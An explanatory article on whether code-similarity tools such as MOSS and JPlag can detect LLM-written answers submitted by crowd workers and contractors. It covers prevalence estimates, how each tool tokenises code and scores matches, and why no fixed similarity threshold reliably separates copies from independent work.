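# Can Code-Similarity Detectors Such as MOSS and JPlag Flag LLM-Written Answers in Human Evaluation Data and Crowdsourced Annotation?

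## LLM-written answers in data that is meant to come from people

Human evaluation data are answers, ratings or task solutions that an organisation collects from people to judge or train an AI system. Some of the data come from crowdsourced annotation, in which many paid workers on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific each supply labels or short texts. AI developers also hire contractors, sometimes thousands of them, through firms such as Scale AI and Mercor. The requester, who posts the tasks and pays for the answers, usually sees the answer but not the worker producing it. This has mattered more since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a large language model (LLM), which is a program that writes text or code in response to a request. A worker can now give an LLM almost any task that fits in a text box and submit the result as their own.

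### Programs, summaries and ratings

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pays software professionals to write programs so that it can compare their results with those of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how people attempted a collection of tasks called HCAST. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, with screen and audio recording running, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts, excluding failures, attempts at tasks it did not need, and attempts with other problems, such as prohibited use of AI tools.

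The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one person who uses an LLM against the rules can change it substantially. Suppose two people each need 60 minutes and a third gets an LLM to do the job in 10. The task is then recorded as 33 minutes long, and an AI system that solves it gets credit for a task about half as long as it should be. RE-Bench, a companion set of seven eight-hour machine learning problems, uses scores instead of times. METR averaged the scores of people who had worked for seven to nine hours and used that average as the score an AI system had to reach.

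Other requesters want prose. For example, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers 1 dollar per summary to summarize the abstract of a medical research paper in about 100 words.

The shortest answers are labels and ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for training LLMs on human preferences. An annotator reads two LLM responses to the same request and picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marks neither as valid. Three to five people rate each pair independently, and each writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. A choice among seven options carries almost no trace of who or what made it, whereas a hundred-line program can carry many.

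### What requesters lose and what workers gain

The reason a requester needs unaided answers depends on the task. The summaries come from an earlier experiment on how information gets lost as people retell it to one another, and an LLM's summary doesn't show what people leave out. Surveys are meant to measure what people in some population think. The reason is less obvious for preference ratings, since an LLM can rate responses too, and some datasets rely on one. Wang and colleagues give three reasons against using an LLM: GPT-4, which earlier datasets had used as the judge, reached only 86 percent accuracy on a standard test of such judgements; it tends to prefer its own responses; and OpenAI's terms of use can restrict what a company does with the resulting data. Cost is also a reason to want unaided answers, since a requester who would accept an LLM's answer could get it directly for a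 fraction of the price.

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for labelling tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by stance on a law. Judged against labels from trained research assistants, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost.

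Workers can make the same calculation. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that each summary would take four minutes, which works out to 15 dollars an hour. Someone who pastes the instructions into ChatGPT and gets a summary within a minute earns at least 60 dollars an hour. METR's bonuses for speed create a similar incentive, which is presumably one reason for the recordings.

Speed may not be the only reason people use LLMs to answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) logged what participants did during an online survey. Suspected LLM users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that the suspected users were rushing, and they may have been trying to save effort.

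Habit matters too, at least among programmers. METR (2026) reported trouble with a study that paid experienced developers 50 dollars an hour and randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour, so AI is not the only explanation. Still, many good programmers in 2026 would rather not write code without AI, and those who agree to do so for a requester may not be typical.

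### Pasting, editing and asking for advice

Workers can use an LLM by pasting its output, editing with it, or asking it for advice. A worker who pastes gives the LLM the task and submits the output more or less unchanged. Editing ranges from having an LLM tidy the grammar of the worker's own paragraph to reworking an LLM's draft. A worker who asks for advice wants an explanation of the question, or a hint about which method to try, and then writes the answer alone. Pasting leaves the LLM's wording in the data, editing leaves some of it, and advice may leave none, even where the LLM determined the answer. For ratings, the distinction nearly disappears, because a worker who follows the LLM's advice about which response is better submits the same rating as one who pastes.

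*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) distinguishes revision and full generation from a further kind of LLM use, agentic completion, in which a program fills in the entire questionnaire and selects which questions to skip. The program built for that study imitates a particular real respondent, and its last step removes stylistic habits that might show that an LLM wrote the answers. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants in the summer of 2025.

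A requester can seldom tell from the finished text which of these uses produced it. For this reason, Xu and Malkin counted any LLM help with a written answer as LLM use, although they think help with editing would not harm a study, while answers without human input are a serious problem. Their figures, like most others, therefore include both harmless and harmful uses.

Not all requesters forbid LLM use. The people who set the RE-Bench scores had access to AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn only that the human scores may be too high as a result. NVIDIA's guidelines encouraged annotators to search the internet but did not let them use LLMs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 120 who described when LLM use by crowd workers would be acceptable, only 14 said never. About half named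 cases where some help would be fine, most often polishing the language of an answer whose content is the worker's own, and a few mentioned workers who write in a second language. A third pointed to studies where workers may use LLMs freely, usually because the study is about LLM use. So even solid proof that a worker used an LLM doesn't show that the worker broke a rule or that the answer is any worse for the requester's purpose.

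### How common it is

The estimate that made the problem widely known, that 33 to 46 percent of workers used LLMs, comes from Veselovsky and colleagues. They analysed summaries that 44 workers wrote around 1 June 2023, of which 46 remained after they removed duplicates. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own LLM-text classifier, a program that estimates from one answer alone whether an LLM wrote it. They trained it on human texts from the earlier experiment and 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent) as more likely synthetic than not. With the threshold raised to a probability of 98 percent, it flagged 15 (33 percent).

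The keystroke logs gave some support to the classifier, which labeled as human all five summaries that contained no pasted text. But the sample had only 46 summaries, and the 95 percent confidence intervals around the two figures together span 20 to 61 percent. The researchers had also picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the result is a warning about one kind of job in 2023. In the group's later experiment on Prolific, obstacles such as a ban on copy-and-paste reduced LLM use but did not end it.

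Xu and Malkin have the most informative recent numbers, from a survey about drones and privacy that they ran in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using an LLM. They flagged 4 of 50 participants (8 percent) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84 percent) on Mechanical Turk, using the same survey and entry requirements on both.

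Neither number generalizes well. Four people in fifty is consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 19 percent, and a longer version of the survey on the same platform gave a rate of 2 percent. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a group they had asked not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, about 41 percent of participants came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were acting together, and complaints about data quality there long predate ChatGPT. Nobody knows for certain which participants used an LLM, because the logs would miss someone who retyped an LLM's answer and could wrongly flag someone who drafted in a word processor.

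Xu and Malkin cite two other estimates. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 34 percent of participants said they had used LLMs. A separate estimate, based on how similar the texts were, is that about 30 percent of open-ended survey answers since ChatGPT's release were AI-generated. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had seen LLM-generated responses, and the share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience. Researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, while those who never checked for LLM-generated responses would have reported none. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI on the survey.

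There are documented cases of LLM use by contractors who write data for AI developers, but no estimate of how common it is. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor who had used it shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit LLMs and that it removes anyone whose AI use it confirms. According to an internal document, the people who check contractors' work should not trust GPTZero or any other AI detector, and should judge "the overall pattern, not one clue".

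People have submitted LLM-written answers in place of their own since about the time ChatGPT came out. Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine Inc. had obtained, reported that contributors to a Scale AI project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024 submitted large amounts of spam, including "GPT-generated thought processes", and that many of them were still paid.

This evidence suggests that the prevalence of LLM use (the share of workers or answers in a dataset that involve it) can range from almost none to most, depending on the platform, the task and what the requester told people. Applying one of these percentages to a new dataset would therefore be a guess.

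### Where similarity comes in

Of the 44 researchers who had seen LLM answers in their data, 14 told Velutharambath and colleagues that high similarity among several workers' answers was one of the signs. They mostly judged similarity by eye, but programs can measure it in code. Universities have used MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) and JPlag since the 1990s to find students who copy one another's programming homework. Both compare all the submissions to one task and rank the pairs that share long runs of code.

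Such a ranking can reveal that two answers share a source, either because one came from the other or because both came from a third text. The requester, however, wants to know who or what wrote a particular answer. These questions are closely related in a programming class, where copying is the offence. But two crowd workers who each paste an LLM's program have not copied from each other, and although their answers share a source, the LLM generates a new answer for each of them. MOSS or JPlag can help only if those answers resemble each other more closely than the answers of two people who worked alone.

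## How MOSS and JPlag compute similarity

MOSS and JPlag measure how much structure two programs share. Their input is the pool, meaning all the answers to one task. They use no information about who submitted an answer or how long it took, and JPlag does not search the internet, according to its documentation. Alex Aiken developed MOSS in 1994 and has run it as an online service since 1997. JPlag began in 1996 at what is now the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where researchers still maintain it.

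Both tools parse each program and replace it with a list of tokens, which leaves out names, comments and layout. They discard code that the requester supplied with the task, then look for shared runs of tokens and rank the pairs of programs for a person to inspect. They differ mainly in how they find the shared runs and how much of the result they show.

### From code to tokens

In a code-similarity detector, a token is a unit of code such as "loop start" or "assignment", not a piece of a word as in an LLM. JPlag's *Adding New Languages*, a guide for programmers who extend the tool, explains how JPlag produces tokens. A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, in which a function might contain a loop and the loop an assignment. JPlag walks through the tree and records a token each time it enters or leaves a relevant part, so a loop produces one token at its start and another at its end.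 Declarations, assignments, function calls and statements that redirect the program, such as "return" and "break", each produce a token. Names, types, numbers, strings and arithmetic operators produce none.

The table below shows two short Java functions that add up a list of numbers and differ only in their names. Their tokens follow the scheme for Java in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002).

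| Function A | Function B | Tokens for both |
|---|---|---|
| `int total(int[] prices) {` | `int addUp(int[] scores) {` | variable definition, method start |
| `int sum = 0;` | `int result = 0;` | variable definition, assignment |
| `int i = 0;` | `int j = 0;` | variable definition, assignment |
| `while (i < prices.length) {` | `while (j < scores.length) {` | loop start |
| `sum += prices[i];` | `result += scores[j];` | assignment |
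| `i++;` | `j++;` | assignment |
| `}` | `}` | loop end |
| `return sum;` | `return result;` | return |
| `}` | `}` | method end |

Both functions become the same list of 12 tokens, so the pair scores 100 percent. Suppose function B instead multiplies the scores, with `1` in place of `0` on the second line and `*=` in place of `+=` on the fifth. Neither edit changes the tokens, so the score is still 100 percent, even though the functions now perform different calculations.

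Prechelt and colleagues chose tokens that capture the parts of a program that are hard to change. A student who copies homework can quickly rename every variable without understanding the code, but restructuring the program takes some skill. They also tried to avoid chance matches, so JPlag records "method start" where a simpler tool would record an opening brace.

MOSS does something similar, though its tokens are less well documented. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a separate front end for each language, which removes features that should not distinguish two documents. For code, one option is to replace every variable name with the letter V. An early version of MOSS treated two passages as equal only if a consistent renaming would turn one into the other. Its developers found that replacing all the names with a single constant and requiring slightly longer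 matches worked just as well.

A human reader might recognise LLM-written code by its comments and names, so discarding them removes evidence that a requester looking for LLM use could need. Rimpf (2025) took up this problem in *Incorporation of Text Content Similarity into Token-Based Source Code Plagiarism Detection*, a bachelor's thesis at KIT. In a first-year programming course there, submissions that looked plagiarised had similar comments, some in the style of an LLM. Standard JPlag discards comments, so Rimpf built an extension that compares them separately and adds any matches to the result for the code.

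MOSS and JPlag can also compare only answers in languages they can parse. MOSS supports about two dozen languages, including C, Java, Python and JavaScript, but not Rust, Go or TypeScript. JPlag supports all of these, though its support for some is less mature. If workers may choose their own language, the requester has to split the answers into a smaller pool for each language.

### Code that many answers share

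Programming tasks often come with code that every honest answer will contain, such as a function header, a routine that loads the data, or a few tests. Suppose a requester supplies 20 tokens of code, and two workers independently extend it to programs of 40 and 50 tokens. Even if the workers' own code has nothing in common, the supplied code makes up 40 of the 90 tokens in the two programs, so the pair scores 44 percent.

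Both tools can remove this effect if the user submits the supplied code as a separate file or folder. JPlag then ignores any match that also occurs in that code. MOSS processes the supplied code like any other document but marks it, and discards every match that involves it.

MOSS also ignores any passage that appears in more than a set number of programs, 10 by default, according to the usage notes in the script that users run to submit files. This makes sense in a programming class, where a passage that many students share probably came from the lecturer or the textbook. In crowdsourced data, it can hide the LLM-written answers a requester is looking for. Suppose 300 people answer a task and 12 of them paste LLM-written programs that contain the same passage. MOSS will treat that passage as supplied code and leave it out of the results, although it would have reported the passage if only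 eight people had pasted it.

A requester can avoid this by setting the limit to a very large number, such as a million, so that MOSS reports all matches however common they are. But ordinary idioms that many people write independently will then reappear in the results. Course staff at the University of Waterloo have a script that runs MOSS with almost no such filtering. JPlag has no equivalent rule among its options, so it counts common passages unless they are in the supplied code.

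### Winnowing in MOSS

MOSS stores only a sample of each program, which Schleimer and colleagues call its fingerprints, and looks for fingerprints that two programs share. The sampling has to be consistent, so that if two programs contain the same passage, MOSS picks the same part of it in both.

MOSS first cuts the list of tokens into k-grams, which are runs of k consecutive tokens. These overlap, so a program of 10 tokens has eight 3-grams, one starting at each of its first eight tokens. (Schleimer and colleagues explain the method with characters of text, but it works the same way for tokens.) MOSS then computes a number called a hash for each k-gram. Identical k-grams always have the same hash, and different ones almost never do.

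Each hash can be computed quickly from the previous one. If each token has a one-digit code and a program begins 4, 7, 2, 9, the first 3-gram can have the hash 472. Subtracting the leading 400, multiplying by 10 and adding 9 gives the next hash, 729. Each new hash takes the same amount of work however large k is. Real hash functions use a much larger base than 10 and limit the size of the result.

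MOSS then selects which hashes to keep as fingerprints. If it kept every tenth one, a single extra token at the start of a program would shift all the later positions, and two otherwise identical programs might have no fingerprints in common. Earlier tools kept every hash divisible by some number p. This solves the problem of shifting positions, but a long shared passage may contain no such hash, and the tool then misses it.

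Winnowing slides a window of w hashes over the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If there is a tie, it keeps the rightmost one. In the example below, k = 3, w = 4, and two 10-token programs share a run of six tokens. The run produces four hashes, shown in bold.

- Program A: 31, 12, **58, 23, 71, 40**, 9, 66
- Program B: 85, **58, 23, 71, 40**, 5, 90, 17

Program A has five windows. The first contains the hashes 31, 12, 58 and 23, the smallest of which is 12. The smallest hashes in the remaining windows are 12, 23, 9 and 9, so MOSS keeps 12, 23 and 9 as fingerprints. In program B, the smallest hashes are 23, 23, 5, 5 and 5, so MOSS keeps 23 and 5. MOSS finds the match because both programs have the fingerprint 23.

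This always happens with a shared run of six tokens, because the run produces four shared hashes, enough to fill a window in both programs, and the choice within a window depends only on the hashes in it. In general, a run of w + k − 1 tokens contains w k-grams, which fill a window, so MOSS is guaranteed to catch any shared run at least that long. It ignores runs shorter than k tokens because they don't contain a complete k-gram.

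Whether MOSS detects a match between those lengths depends on the surrounding code. Suppose the programs had shared only five tokens, with the hashes 58, 71 and 40, and the other hashes were the same as before. In program A, every window that includes one of these three would also include a smaller hash, either 12 or 9. MOSS would keep none of the three and miss the match.

Winnowing keeps an expected 2/(w + 1) of the hashes if they are random. When the window moves one step to the right, the old and new windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and the smallest of these is equally likely to be in any position. If it is at the right end, it has just entered the window, and MOSS keeps it as a new fingerprint. If it is at the left end, it has just left the window, and MOSS has to keep another hash. Anywhere else, it was already the smallest hash in the old window, so MOSS adds nothing. Two of the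 w + 1 positions therefore lead to a new fingerprint.

With w = 4, winnowing is expected to keep 40 percent of hashes, and with w = 100, about 2 percent. Schleimer and colleagues tested the larger window on 500,000 web pages and found a share of 1.99 percent, almost exactly as the formula predicts. They also proved that no method that chooses using only a window's contents can keep a share below 1.5/(w + 1), so winnowing is fairly close to the best possible. A method that keeps only hashes divisible by p, with p set to keep the same share, would miss about 13.5 percent of the runs that winnowing is guaranteed to catch. On the web pages, that method also left one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters without a fingerprint.

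Real programs are less random than this calculation assumes. For example, a long list of similar assignment statements repeats the same k-gram many times, and ordinary winnowing would keep nearly all of the equal hashes. MOSS uses a variant that, in a tie, reuses the hash it has already chosen where possible, and the guarantee still holds.

The choice of k determines which matches are treated as coincidence. For every type of document they tried, Schleimer and colleagues found a value of k at which the matches were probably copies, and an only slightly smaller value at which many obvious false positives appeared. They judged this from sample results, not a formal experiment, and they do not give the values of k and w that MOSS uses for code. The submission script has no option to change these values. A requester therefore has to accept a threshold that the developers set by looking at copied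 work, years before anyone could paste a program from an LLM.

### Greedy string tiling in JPlag

JPlag compares the full token lists of each pair using greedy string tiling, a method Michael Wise developed for an earlier detector. Wise's *YAP3* explains that an older algorithm could lose most of a match if someone added a few print statements, and that it had trouble with blocks of code that had moved. Tiling can find the blocks in any order.

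The method works as follows:

1. Find the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs, using only tokens that are not yet part of a match.
2. Mark the run in both programs as a "tile". No later match can use these tokens.
3. Repeat until no remaining shared run is as long as the minimum match length.

Because each token can belong to only one tile, a single loop in program A cannot match five similar loops in program B. The method is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest run first. This does not always maximize the total number of matched tokens, but a search that guaranteed the maximum would take too long. JPlag also uses hashes to find candidate runs quickly and then checks them token by token.

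The similarity score is the share of the two programs that the tiles cover:

similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (length of A + length of B)

The factor of 2 accounts for each matched token occurring in both programs. Suppose programs of 40 and 50 tokens share one run of 15 tokens and another of 12. JPlag marks the run of 15 first and then the run of 12, for a total of 27 matched tokens. The score is 2 × 27 / (40 + 50) = 54/90, or 60 percent.

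Now suppose the longer program had one more token in the middle of the run of 15, perhaps because its author chose to print an intermediate result. The program is now 51 tokens long, and the run is split into pieces of 7 and 8 tokens. With a minimum match length of 9, JPlag ignores both pieces and counts only the run of 12, so the score is 24/91, or 26 percent. The extra token more than halves the score, although the programs still share the same 27 tokens.

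If the requester lowered the minimum to 7, both pieces would count again and the score would be 54/91, or 59 percent. But a lower minimum also lets in more chance matches between answers that two people wrote independently. Prechelt and colleagues used 9 as the default for Java and tried twelve values between 3 and 40. They found that JPlag separated copies from independent work about equally well unless the minimum was far from its best value. The exact setting therefore matters little across a whole class, but it can greatly change the score of an individual pair.

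JPlag's guide to adding languages still gives nine tokens as the standard minimum match length, though developers can choose another number if a language needs it. The default now depends on the language, and JPlag shows the value it used in each report. Answers with fewer tokens than the minimum can't match anything, so a function that produces only eight tokens will never match when the minimum is nine.

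JPlag also has an option called match merging, which joins neighbouring matches across small gaps to counter attempts to disguise copying. It would not help in the example above under the default settings. According to a 2025 copy of JPlag's README file on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, merging takes effect only if JPlag can make at least six merges in a pair of programs. The two programs above have only three matching pieces, which allow at most two merges.

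The formula gives what JPlag calls the average similarity. JPlag's *Match ranking*, a help page for an older version, also describes a maximum similarity, which is the percentage of tokens matched in one program or the other, whichever is higher. In the original example, the matches cover 27 of 40 tokens in the shorter program and 27 of 50 in the longer one, so the maximum is 67.5 percent. The two measures differ more when one program is much longer than the other. If a 40-token program appears in full inside a 200-token program, the average similarity is 33 percent, but the maximum is 100 percent. This could matter if a worker pastes an LLM's function into a much longer answer.

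### What each tool returns

The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the pool. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) points out that 50 submissions already make 1,225 pairs. JPlag can compare about 3,600 large submissions, or 6.5 million pairs, in 15 minutes on a laptop. But nobody can read that many pairs, so both tools show the user only the highest-scoring ones.

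MOSS returns a web page that lists pairs of programs with similar code and highlights the matching passages. According to its usage notes, it shows at most 250 results by default. Schleimer and colleagues say that MOSS ranks matches by the number of shared fingerprints, whereas JPlag by default ranks pairs by average similarity. Two 300-token programs that share 60 tokens would therefore tend to rank above two identical 40-token programs in MOSS, but far below them in JPlag.

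JPlag's *Report Viewer* documentation describes a fuller report. A histogram shows the scores of all pairs, and a table ranks the top pairs. The user can open any pair in the table to see the two programs side by side, with the length of each match in tokens. JPlag also groups similar submissions into clusters, which can reveal a set of similar answers that would otherwise be scattered across many rows. The table includes 2,500 pairs by default, but the limit was still 500 in the October 2024 README, so older installations may show fewer.

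These limits matter more for LLM use than for ordinary copying. A student who copies usually produces one or two suspicious pairs. But if 40 of 200 workers paste similar programs from the same LLM, those programs form 780 of the 19,900 pairs in the pool, and MOSS would show at most 250 pairs in total. A requester also cannot use the MOSS list to calculate homogeneity, the average similarity over all pairs in a group, because the list leaves out pairs with low scores. In JPlag, the user can remove the limit and export the scores to a spreadsheet.

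MOSS and JPlag scores are not interchangeable. Prechelt and colleagues ran both tools on the same sets of student programs and converted MOSS's results to JPlag's formula. The MOSS scores were generally quite a bit lower, and they used a cutoff of 30 percent for MOSS and 50 percent for JPlag. At the time, they could not explain the gap because Aiken had not yet published how MOSS worked.

Both tools' rankings are meant to help a person decide which programs to examine. *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the official MOSS page, warns that relying on the scores alone is a misuse of the tool, since it cannot determine why two programs are similar.

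MOSS and JPlag also differ in where they process the data. MOSS runs on a server at Stanford, and anyone who has the web address of a report can read the submitted code in it, usually for 14 days, though the address contains a random number that makes it hard to guess. The free service is for non-commercial use only, with a limit of 100 submissions a day, and companies have to go through a separate firm, Similix. JPlag is open source. It runs entirely on the user's own computer, which may be reason enough for an AI developer with confidential evaluation tasks to choose it.

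### Plain text

Many of the answers that requesters collect are prose, and both tools have a mode for it, though neither is a main feature.

MOSS's plain-text mode is called "ascii". A 2002 copy of the submission script lists it as an option, and Schleimer and colleagues mention that MOSS supports several text formats, but the list of languages on the official page no longer includes plain text. Some people have also used the mode for code. A University of Waterloo script selects it by default, with a comment that it seems to find matches better than the language-specific modes. That may be because a text comparison keeps the names and comments that the other modes discard. A requester who wants to use the mode should first submit two texts with a known overlap, to check that the server still accepts the option and finds the match.

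The method for prose is the same as for code, except that there is no program structure to extract. MOSS removes the white space and makes k-grams from the remaining characters, so two answers match only where they share a long enough run of identical characters.

JPlag's page at KIT lists natural language text among the supported formats, but the README describes the text mode as "naive, use with caution" and gives its status as "legacy", while the Java and Python modes are listed as mature. JPlag splits the text into tokens with CoreNLP, a toolkit for processing human language, and then looks for shared runs of tokens as it does in code. The match merging option works on any list of tokens, but the option that removes dead code and puts statements into a standard order is available only for Java and C++.

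The text modes lack the step that makes these tools effective on code. JPlag produces the same tokens after a programmer renames a variable, but in text mode, replacing "big" with "large" ends the run of matching words.

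## What a high or a low score establishes

Suppose JPlag gives the programs of two crowd workers a similarity score of 85 percent. A requester who rejects both answers because of that number is relying on a chain of reasoning:

1. 85 percent is a high score for this task.
2. Two people who worked independently would rarely score so high.
3. So the two answers share a source.
4. So someone broke a rule.

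JPlag supplies only the similarity score in this chain, and so does MOSS. The MOSS page says the tool "has no way of knowing why codes are similar". It also says that a case for plagiarism should stand on its own once a person has read the code, whether the similarity was first found by MOSS or by a person.

### Alike by coincidence

Independent answers to short tasks often score high because there are few sensible ways to write ten lines of code. Pang and Vahid (2023), in *Variability-Inducing Requirements for Programs*, describe this problem in an introductory C++ course at the University of California, Riverside. In one exercise, students had to write a program that reads a number and counts down until both digits are the same, so 46 gives 46, 45, 44. In a class of about 300 students, 490 pairs scored above 9 out of 10 on a checker derived from MOSS. The two instructors usually couldn't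 tell from reading the code whether it had been copied or was similar by coincidence. Many exercises in the first weeks produced such long lists of similar pairs that the instructors didn't check them.

They then changed five exercises to give students more choices. The countdown program also had to print the distance between the first and last numbers. One student did this with a subtraction and another with a counter inside the loop, a difference that would lower the score of two otherwise matching programs from 10 to 8.8. Another exercise had listed three punctuation marks to look for, and nearly everyone tested for them in the listed order. When the new instructions mentioned only "end-of-sentence punctuation", students used different orders.

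The average number of pairs scoring at least 9 fell from 687 to 135 per exercise. The class grew from 329 students to 539, so if nearly everyone submitted, the rate fell from about 1 pair in 80 to 1 in 1,100. The share of students with at least one such match fell from 65 to 22 percent (the paper's abstract gives 52 and 20 percent). The two terms differed in other ways, including a more lenient policy on late work, though Pang and Vahid doubt that this policy had nearly as large an effect. Nobody knows how many of the pairs were real copies.

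A requester could use the same trick, but it makes the task take longer, as it did for the students, whose average time rose from 18 to 31 minutes. A requester who pays by the hour would pay for the extra time, and one who wants to know how long a task takes people, as METR does, would be timing a different task.

Vahid, Pang and Denzler (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection*, treat 90 percent similarity as suspicious only in exercises where solutions can vary, and they ignore any exercise in which more than half the class matches someone at that level. The rule assumes that most of the class is not cheating, which may be wrong on a crowdsourcing platform. Xu and Malkin suspected 84 percent of their Mechanical Turk participants of using an LLM. If most workers pasted similar programs from an LLM, the rule would exclude the task as one that naturally produces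 similar answers.

### The number of pairs

A detector compares every answer with every other, so coincidental matches add up. A pool of n answers makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 answers make 124,750. Suppose a requester picks a cutoff that only 1 unrelated pair in 10,000 would reach. Even if all 500 people worked alone, the requester should expect about 12 pairs to reach it, involving up to 24 people. With 50 answers and the same cutoff, the expected number is 0.12. How much 12 false pairs matter depends on how many true pairs also reach the cutoff.

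The figure of 12 is an average, and one pool may have no false pairs while another has 40. False pairs can come in groups because a worker who writes the most conventional solution may match dozens of others, so a cluster of similar answers can also be a coincidence.

A requester would also have trouble finding out which score is that rare. Seeing even one would take about 10,000 unrelated pairs, which requires 142 answers that people are known to have written independently (142 × 141 / 2 = 10,011). Few requesters have that many for a new task. If the task is old enough, they could use answers from before November 2022, which at least were not written with ChatGPT.

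### Why no fixed threshold works

Sağlam and Schmid collected six sets of student programs in Java and C++, each with 18 to 626 programs. The tasks ranged from a graph exercise of about 85 lines to a board game of about 1,500. After they removed the copies they could identify, the median score of the remaining pairs was 0 percent for the graph exercise and about 16 percent for the board game. A quarter of the board game pairs scored above 19 percent, while three-quarters of the graph pairs scored below 9 percent. A score of 19 percent is therefore unremarkable for the board game but worth checking for the graph exercise.

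They also object to using thresholds to evaluate detectors. The right threshold differs between datasets, so researchers can set it only after seeing the scores, and they may then choose one that favours a particular tool. A threshold also hides how clearly the copies stand out. With a cutoff of 50 percent, copies that score 51 and 95 percent both count as detected, although a person scanning a ranked list could easily overlook the one at 51.

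Sağlam and Schmid instead compare the distribution of scores for unrelated pairs with the distribution for copies paired with their sources. One of their measures is the difference between the two medians. Another is the lower quartile of the copies' scores minus the upper quartile of the unrelated pairs' scores. If the result is positive, about three-quarters of the copies score higher than about three-quarters of the unrelated pairs.

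A requester can't calculate either measure for a real pool, since nobody has labelled the copies. The requester can still check JPlag's histogram for pairs that are much more similar than the rest. This is a reasonable way to find a few copies among many independent answers. It fails when most of the answers come from LLMs, because the bulk of the histogram no longer shows how similar people's own answers are.

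### From a shared source to a broken rule

Suppose two workers' 300-line programs match too closely for coincidence. One worker may have copied from the other, both may have adapted the same published solution, both may have used an LLM, or one person may hold both accounts. The score could be the same in each case. It is also the same whichever worker did the copying, so the worker who was copied looks as guilty as the one who copied. Some requesters allow internet searches or LLM help, in which case the workers may have broken no rules.

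Repeated matches between the same two people are more informative. Vahid and colleagues mark two students as potential collaborators if they match on at least half of the exercises that count, and as very likely collaborators at two-thirds. Two students would rarely match that often by chance. But repeated matches are a sign of contact between the two, and strangers who each use an LLM might well match different people on each task. Vahid and colleagues regard cases that rest on similarity alone as potentially weak. Over three terms they penalised 30 of about 300 students. All 30 eventually admitted to cheating, and most of the cases rested on evidence other than similarity.

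### Copies that score low

Rewriting a copy, by hand or automatically, can lower its score into the range of unrelated pairs. Sağlam and Schmid tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite five student programs from each of five tasks in response to 15 different requests. They also had it write programs from the task description alone, but those programs have no source in the pool. The table gives median scores in percent and the differences between them in percentage points. The last column shows the difference with JPlag's match merging option, which joins neighbouring matches across small gaps.

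| Task | Unrelated pairs | GPT-4 rewrite and its source | Difference | Difference with match merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree (Java) | 0 | 67 | 67 | 78 |
| Social network (Java) | 5 | 55 | 50 | 68 |
| Homework 5 (C++) | 12 | 41 | 29 | 37 |
| Tic-tac-toe (Java) | 6 | 28 | 22 | 31 |
| Homework 1 (C++) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The 50 percent cutoff that Prechelt and colleagues once used for JPlag would miss more than half of the rewrites on three of the five tasks. On Homework 1, a quarter of the rewrites scored below 9.7 percent, lower than a typical pair of unrelated programs. Most of the spanning tree rewrites were easy to spot.

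GPT-4 sometimes changed what a program did, and some of its output was incomplete. A requester who tests the answers would catch many of these failures without a similarity detector, so some of the low scores in the table probably belong to programs that would not help someone cheat.

### Two defences

JPlag has two defences against disguised copying. One of them, token sequence normalisation, runs before the comparison. It marks the tokens with which parts of the program depend on which others, removes code that has no effect, and puts the rest into a standard order. Two programs that differ only in code that has no effect, or in the order of statements that don't depend on each other, end up with the same list of tokens.

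Subsequence match merging, the option in the table's last column, runs after the comparison and joins matches separated by gaps until there are none left to join. It can be used without knowing what caused the gaps, so it can help against disguises that nobody anticipated.

Normalisation is very effective against the disguises it targets. In one of Sağlam and Schmid's tests, an automatic tool reduced the median similarity score of copies to between 5 and 20 percent. On the tic-tac-toe task, the copies scored slightly lower than unrelated programs. Normalisation raised the median to at least 97 percent on the four Java tasks and to about 40 percent on the two C++ tasks. Adding match merging raised the C++ median to about 74 percent. Against a different automatic disguise, normalisation did not help, but merging widened the difference between copies and unrelated pairs by 6 to 22 points.

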